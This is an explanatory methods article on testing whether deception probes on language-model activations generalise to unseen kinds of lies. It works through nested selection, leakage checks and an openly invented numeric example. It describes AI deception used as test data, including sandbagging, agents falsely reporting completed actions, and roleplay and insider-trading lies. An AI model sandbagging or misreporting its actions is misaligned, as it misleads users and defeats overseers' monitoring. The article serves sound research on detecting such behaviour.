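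A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, which looks more like a changed belief than acting. When they instead used prompts from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, and then asked Gemini to stop roleplaying, it almost always returned to its real identity, which looks more like acting. Hopkins and colleagues took their factual and roleplay scenarios from MASK, so their neutral question may not show what the model believed while roleplaying.

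These arguments don't prove that strategic and reflexive deception have different internal causes. If the causes do differ, a test set that mixes the two kinds could make a good detector of strategic deception look poor.

### Checks for the competing explanations

A low score on an unseen kind of lie could mean that the detector learned a shortcut, that the labels are wrong, or that the new behaviour isn't really the same kind it was trained on. More than one of these can be true, but different checks can help tell them apart.

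| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector learned a shortcut | Compare honest responses that differ only in the suspected feature | The detector separates them |
| The labels are wrong | Have several people relabel a sample without seeing the scores, then rescore the detector | AUROC rises on the cases where they agree |
| The behaviours differ | Change what the listener knows or what the model stands to gain | One behaviour changes accordingly and the other doesn't |

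In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report that their text-based detector caught 89% of sandbagging when the data mixed responses from different models, but only 2% when honest and deceptive responses came from the same model. The detector could also separate honest responses by different models, so it had learned to recognize which model wrote a response. A probe could learn the same thing if its honest and deceptive examples came from different models.

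Another useful test is to train a detector on the held-out kind of lie. For nine of their ten datasets, Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained on part of the dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest. The labels in those nine can't contain many random errors, and the activations hold enough information to predict them. But the probes could just as easily have learned a consistent labelling mistake or a shortcut as deception, so a high score doesn't establish that the labels are valid.

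Researchers can also keep the behaviour the same and change how they produce it. Cooney and colleagues prompted a model with no special training to deny knowing the user's gender. The probe trained on instructed lies still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, so special training can't be the only cause of its failure. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that special training, rather than the type of lie, caused its later drop.

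### Testing a narrower target

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about intent by making a smaller claim. Smith and colleagues suggest that specified behaviours in current models would be a useful target for a detector and harder to fake, even if they aren't strategic deception. For example, a builder could count a report as positive when an agent claims to have completed an action but its log shows that it didn't. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of comparison to label agents' reports. The builder can then hold out agents and tasks for testing, and anyone can check the labels against the logs.

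Replacing "deception" with "known falsehood" only partly simplifies the definition, because researchers still have to establish what the model believed. The definition can also include answers that mislead nobody. EleutherAI cites a response that Liars' Bench labels deceptive, in which the model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, then says it will give a deceptive answer and places Ankara in Luxembourg.

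How narrow the target can be depends on what the operator wants to conclude. Cooney and colleagues point out that a detector of general misbehaviour can help auditors decide what to investigate, even if some of what it flags isn't lying. A claim that a model has no hidden goal needs much stronger evidence about its beliefs. A detector tested only on false claims about completed actions wouldn't provide that evidence, and it could miss an agent that misleads its user by leaving something out.

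## A full protocol worked through with numbers

Suppose a builder wants to show that a deception probe works on kinds of deception absent from its training data. The builder, the datasets and the builder's scores are invented. The six datasets cover instructed lies, roleplay, bluffing in a game, insider trading, false reports by agents, and sandbagging. Each has 250 honest and 250 deceptive responses. The same language model wrote every response, so a probe can't use the writer's identity as a shortcut.

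The probe is a logistic regression. The builder plans to try ten layers, four pooling rules and six regularization strengths, which makes 240 configurations, and writes them all down before scoring any.

### Nested selection

The builder has to choose a configuration and also estimate how well the resulting probe will work on a new dataset. Nested selection keeps these two jobs apart by repeating the whole choice for each dataset in turn, without using that dataset:

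1. Remove one dataset, such as sandbagging, along with any response elsewhere that reuses its prompts.
2. For each of the 240 configurations, train five probes. Each probe trains on four of the remaining datasets and gets an AUROC on the fifth.
3. Average the five AUROCs for each configuration, and keep the configuration with the highest average.
4. Refit that configuration on all five remaining datasets. Calculate the scaling of the activations and set the threshold from those five alone.
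5. Score the removed dataset once, and record the AUROC, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.
6. Put the dataset back, remove the next one and start again from step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are leave-one-domain-out selection, but training-domain validation could take their place, since it also needs no target data.

Step 2 takes 5 × 240 = 1,200 fits for each removed dataset, or 7,200 for all six, and step 4 adds six refits. Half of the 7,200 are repeats. For example, the builder trains the probes that leave out both sandbagging and roleplay once when sandbagging is the removed dataset and again when roleplay is. Six datasets form 15 pairs, so a builder who saves the fits needs only 15 × 240 = 3,600.

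The builder sets the threshold in step 4 using honest responses that the probe didn't train on, because a probe with thousands of weights gives its own honest training examples unusually low scores. At the start, the builder sets aside 50 honest responses from each dataset. In each round, the five source datasets supply 250 of these, and the builder sets the threshold so that 12 of them (4.8%) score above it. A limit of 1% would require 299 examples by Gao's calculation.

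The six rounds may select different configurations, such as layer 18 in four rounds and layer 22 in two. This is acceptable because the test evaluates the whole procedure, including how the selected configuration varies with the data.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how much cross-validation underestimates error without the outer loop. They simulated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no real difference between the two classes, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. When they tuned two types of classifier by cross-validation, the selected settings had average cross-validation errors of 37.8% and 41.7%.

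For the first type, nested cross-validation gave 54.2%, slightly too pessimistic because each classifier trained on 39 samples instead of 40. The invented builder's estimate may also be pessimistic, because each tested probe trains on five datasets and the final one will train on six. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the method to earlier work by the statistician Stone, who distinguished using cross-validation to choose a model from using it to assess one.

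### What a sealed dataset adds

After the six rounds, the builder makes the probe that an operator will use by running steps 2 to 4 on all six datasets, which takes 1,440 fits and one refit. The scores from the earlier rounds were measured on other probes. As *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains, a cross-validated error rate describes a way of building models, not any specific model. The builder can test the final probe, with its final threshold, on a seventh dataset that nobody has opened.

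The sealed dataset also guards against bias from decisions people make between runs. Suppose the builder sees a poor score on sandbagging, adds a pooling rule that should help, and runs everything again. The code still removes sandbagging before each choice, but the builder chose the new rule after seeing sandbagging results. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) proves that reported results have no selection bias when the analyst's choices are independent of the data behind them. Reserving separate data for the final estimate is one way to achieve this independence.

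Ideally, someone other than the builder keeps the seventh dataset until the probe, scaling and threshold are final. The builder can test on it only once. If the result is disappointing, it becomes another source dataset, and a new claim must be tested on a new held-out dataset. EleutherAI planned a similar safeguard for its work on anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour without labelled examples of it. It fine-tuned two extra language models to use later as held-out tests.

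### How much the best of 240 can overstate performance

Suppose the builder skips nested selection, scores all 240 configurations on sandbagging and reports the best. Each measured AUROC contains a random error because the dataset is finite. If N errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, then

expected largest error ≤ s √(2 ln N)

With 250 examples of each class and a true AUROC of 0.80, s is about 0.02. For N = 240, the bound is 0.02 × √(2 × 5.48), or about 0.066, and the exact expected value is about 0.056. If every configuration had a true AUROC of 0.80, the builder would report about 0.86 on average.

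Russo and Zou prove a more general version of this bound, which replaces ln N with the mutual information between the random errors and the choice of configuration. This measures how strongly the errors determine the winner. The errors have less influence when some configurations are clearly better than others. For instance, if only ten of the 240 configurations ever win, each with equal probability, ln 240 becomes ln 10 and the bound falls to 0.043.

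Correlated errors also reduce the bias. All 240 probes score the same responses, and probes on neighbouring layers tend to get the same ones wrong. Suppose the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of ρ. Each error is then the sum of a shared part and a separate part with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ). The shared part raises or lowers every configuration's score equally, so it can't affect which one is chosen. With ρ = 0.9, the bound falls from 0.066 to 0.021.

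*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same effect in image classification, where a shared test set stays reliable for more evaluations when the models are similar. It also warns that two models that are 85% similar can still differ by 15 points in accuracy.

A larger test set reduces these random errors, but it doesn't help with configurations that suit one dataset better than others. Suppose each configuration's true AUROC on a given dataset differs from its average over all datasets by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.04. Combining the two sources of variation gives √(0.02² + 0.04²) = 0.045, and the bound rises to 0.15. The winner's score may then be accurate for sandbagging but far too high as a prediction for the next dataset. Nested selection avoids both problems because the held-out dataset has no influence on the choice of configuration.

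### Six scores and the uncertainty between domains

The builder runs the protocol and gets these results. The text-only classifier uses word counts and goes through the same six rounds.

| Removed dataset | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC | Honest responses flagged | Deceptive responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4% | 52% |
| Roleplay | 0.88 | 0.81 | 6% | 54% |
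| Bluffing in a game | 0.84 | 0.70 | 9% | 53% |
| Insider trading | 0.80 | 0.74 | 3% | 24% |
| False reports by agents | 0.75 | 0.66 | 21% | 56% |
| Sandbagging | 0.63 | 0.61 | 8% | 17% |

The probe's mean AUROC is 0.80, and the standard deviation between datasets is 0.10. A 95% interval for the mean over datasets like these uses the t distribution with five degrees of freedom:

0.80 ± 2.57 × 0.10 / √6 = 0.80 ± 0.105

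or about 0.70 to 0.90. The number of responses doesn't appear in this formula, and collecting more of them would hardly help. Even with unlimited responses in every dataset, the standard deviation would fall only from 0.10 to about 0.098, since most of it comes from real differences between the datasets. Six more datasets with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 0.74 to 0.86.

If the builder resampled individual responses instead of datasets, the interval would be about 0.78 to 0.82. That range fairly describes uncertainty about the mean on these six datasets, but the claim concerns datasets the builder hasn't seen.

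#### Why the interval is approximate

The formula assumes six independent scores, but any two probes share four of their five training datasets. A misleading feature in one dataset would affect five of the six probes. If this gives the scores a correlation of 0.2, the standard error should be larger by a factor of √((1 + 5 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)) = 1.58, and the interval becomes roughly 0.63 to 0.97. Six scores are far too few to estimate the correlation, so the builder should call the interval approximate and avoid conclusions that depend on its exact limits.

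Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) faced a similar problem on a larger scale in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, where they measured how often probes on two different language models accept the same false claim. Their 498 combinations of two models and a dataset came from only 15 models and five datasets, so they calculated intervals by resampling whole models instead of treating the combinations as independent. They kept the five datasets fixed, so the intervals don't cover uncertainty about how the results would differ on other datasets.

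They also measured one effect of shared training data by refitting the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data. This lowered the correlation between the errors of logistic-regression probes by 0.043, a small part of the average correlation, which was 0.42 for models from the same family and 0.35 for models from different families.

The t-interval also assumes, as leave-one-domain-out selection does, that the datasets are a random sample from the population of domains the claim covers. Builders usually use the datasets that are available. If real deception differs from all six in the same way, the interval can miss the true mean even when the builder calculates it correctly.

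#### Why the worst domain matters

The interval of 0.70 to 0.90 is for an average over many domains, but an operator may have only one. A 95% interval for a single new dataset also has to include the spread between datasets:

0.80 ± 2.57 × 0.10 × √(1 + 1/6) = 0.80 ± 0.28

The final probe could therefore score anywhere from 0.52 to 1.00 on a sealed seventh dataset and still be consistent with the scores on the first six. A score of 0.85 would confirm that the probe works on that dataset, but would barely change the estimate for an eighth.

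An operator can learn more about the risk from the worst score, 0.63 on sandbagging, than from the mean. But the seventh dataset could score even lower, and the chance of that is one in seven if it is as likely as any of the others to be the hardest.

The builder should also report the worst threshold result, which is on a different dataset. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms on the source datasets, the probe flags 21% of honest reports by agents. Its AUROC there is 0.75, well above its score on sandbagging, so a builder who checked only AUROC would miss this problem.

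### Target data without labels

The builder could try to reduce that 21% by using the agents' reports. Two common ways are to rescale the new activations to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and to move the threshold until it flags a chosen share of the new responses. Both use unlabeled target data, so the method becomes domain adaptation. This may be a good idea for an operator who has already collected traffic, as long as the builder declares it. Yoo and Skapars avoided the issue by scaling their target activations with source statistics.

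EleutherAI's update on anomaly detection separates the two cases. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer accurately when a prompt contained one set of names and follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions that the model answered accurately, then had to flag uses of the unreliable rule on harder questions with new names. Online detectors scored each test example without using the others, while offline detectors could use the whole unlabelled test set. The best average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.87 for online detectors and 0.94 for offline ones.

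The gap of 0.07 doesn't cleanly measure what the unlabelled data add, because the two winning detectors use different formulas. Each was chosen for having the best test score, the online detector from 19 combinations and the offline one from seven. EleutherAI also notes that its offline task may be easy because all the unusual answers in a dataset follow the same rule, so the test set contains many examples of one anomaly. A monitor looking for a single deceptive conversation among thousands wouldn't have that advantage.

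EleutherAI's detailed results also include scores at a "best" layer. These scores involve oracle selection because EleutherAI chose the layer with the highest average test AUROC. The averages of 0.87 and 0.94 avoid that problem because they combine scores from all layers.

Gorbett and colleagues used unlabelled target data in a less obvious way. They trained probes on four datasets and tested them on a fifth, but moved each probe's cutoff so that it accepted the same share of claims in the fifth dataset as in training. They disclose this adjustment, which is reasonable when the share of true claims is about the same in the training and test data.

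In monitoring, that condition usually fails. Suppose half of the training responses are deceptive, but only 100 of 10,000 real conversations are. A cutoff that still flags half of the 10,000 conversations raises 5,000 alarms, and at least 4,900 of those are false.

Moving the cutoff can't change one probe's AUROC, but in this study the cutoffs determined which claims both probes accepted, and a second detector then ranked those claims by how likely they were to be false. For probes based on a difference of averages, that detector's AUROC was 0.82 within a dataset and 0.64 on unseen datasets. It ranked claims worse than chance in 67 of 428 transfer tests. The adaptation doesn't weaken the negative result, because the method did poorly even with help from the target data.

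Sometimes the builder can remove the cause of a shift in scores without any target data. Gorbett and colleagues probed the difference between two copies of a prompt, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". All earlier tokens are identical, so averaging over the prompt divides the difference at the last token by the prompt's length. Median lengths were about 20 tokens on one dataset and 195 on another, so averaging would make the same signal roughly ten times smaller on the longer prompts. They avoided this by reading only the last token.

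### Control checks

#### Shuffled labels

The builder shuffles the honest and deceptive labels within each dataset and runs the full protocol again. The shuffled labels are unrelated to deception, so the mean AUROC over the six removed datasets should be within about 0.02 of 0.5. A clearly higher value means information about the test labels is reaching training or selection. Without nested selection, the best AUROC among 240 independent configurations on one dataset would average about 0.57 even with shuffled labels.

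Copies of a prompt must receive the same shuffled label. Otherwise, memorizing a copy in the training data wouldn't help the probe classify the test copy, and the check would miss the leak. Even a correct shuffle can't detect shortcuts, because it also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label.

The best way to shuffle depends on what else might predict the label. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into a run without written reasoning would produce the right answer. In an experiment like this, copying may work more often from some positions in the text than from others, and a probe could learn the position alone. If the labels were shuffled only among activations at the same position, such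 a probe would still score above chance, which would expose it. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the activations from a question in the same fold, since activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

#### A text-only classifier

Training a classifier on the text alone can reveal shortcuts that shuffling the labels can't. In the original version of the role-play dataset that von Klinski and colleagues built, the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly, because every false answer comes from a persona and every true one from the default assistant. They point out that the training data for several earlier lie detectors had the same flaw. They addressed it by placing both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

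In the invented example, the text-only classifier averages 0.72, so words alone account for much of the probe's 0.80. The probe beats the classifier by 0.10, 0.07, 0.14, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.02 on the six datasets, for a mean difference of 0.08 and a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.12. This interval is much narrower than the one for the probe's own mean because datasets that are hard for the probe are usually hard for the text classifier too. Six datasets can therefore give fairly good evidence that the probe beats a baseline, even though they leave its performance on a new dataset very uncertain.

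The probe's lead on sandbagging is only 0.02, so there is little reason to think the activations help there. The builder should also compare the probe with a baseline that needs no training, such as asking the language model directly, and check how well the activations predict which dataset each response came from.

#### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorizing its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this while studying probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

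| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorizing. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech in an accessible way.

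For the deception probe's control task, the builder can give each scenario a random label and use that label for every response based on the scenario. Within one dataset, a high score on new responses to familiar scenarios means that the probe can recognize scenarios. On a held-out dataset, the control score should be at chance because none of its scenarios appear in training. A higher score suggests that the datasets share scenarios, so the control task also checks for overlap.

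Low selectivity isn't enough to reject a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. For a monitor, a probe's ability to memorize matters less than its score on datasets held out of training, where memorized scenarios don't help.

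### Common errors and the claims that survive them

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields and sorted the causes into eight types. Several apply directly to probes, including duplicates, preprocessing on the test data, and test samples that aren't independent of the training samples. They also count removing borderline cases from a test set as leakage. In their own study of civil war prediction, correcting the leaks eliminated the apparent advantage of complex models over logistic regression.

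An error of this kind seldom makes a result worthless. It usually means that the result supports a narrower claim than the builder made.

| Error | Symptom | Remedy | Claim that remains justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the configuration by its score on the target | The score drops on the next new dataset | Nested selection | The activations contain a usable signal on this target; the score is an upper bound on transfer |
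| Reporting the winner's own selection score | The score is higher than the nested estimate | Score a dataset that played no part in the choice | The configuration is a reasonable one to test next |
| Splitting examples at random across datasets | The score drops when whole datasets are removed | Remove whole datasets | The probe works on new examples from familiar datasets |
| Leaving copies or rewrites of test prompts in training | Control-task scores on a removed dataset are above chance | Group related prompts before splitting | The probe works on new versions of familiar prompts |
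| Scaling or setting thresholds with target data, undeclared | False alarms match the intended rate on every dataset | Use source statistics, or declare the adaptation | The probe works once the operator has unlabelled target data |
| Letting the prompt or dataset give away the label | A text-only classifier does almost as well | Put both classes in the same prompts and datasets | The probe separates these two collections of text |
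| Revising the method after seeing results on removed datasets | Scores rise with each version | Test the final probe on a sealed dataset | The method is promising on the datasets that shaped it |
| Calculating intervals from examples alone | Dataset scores lie far outside the interval | Calculate the interval over datasets | The mean is accurate for these particular datasets |
| Reporting only the mean | One dataset is close to chance | List every score and name the worst | The probe works on average, but perhaps not in a given domain |
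| Reporting only AUROC | False-alarm rates vary widely at a fixed threshold | Fix the threshold on source data and report both error rates | The probe ranks examples well within each dataset |
| Removing borderline cases from the test | Nearly all test examples are obvious | Restore them and report them separately | The probe works on clear cases |
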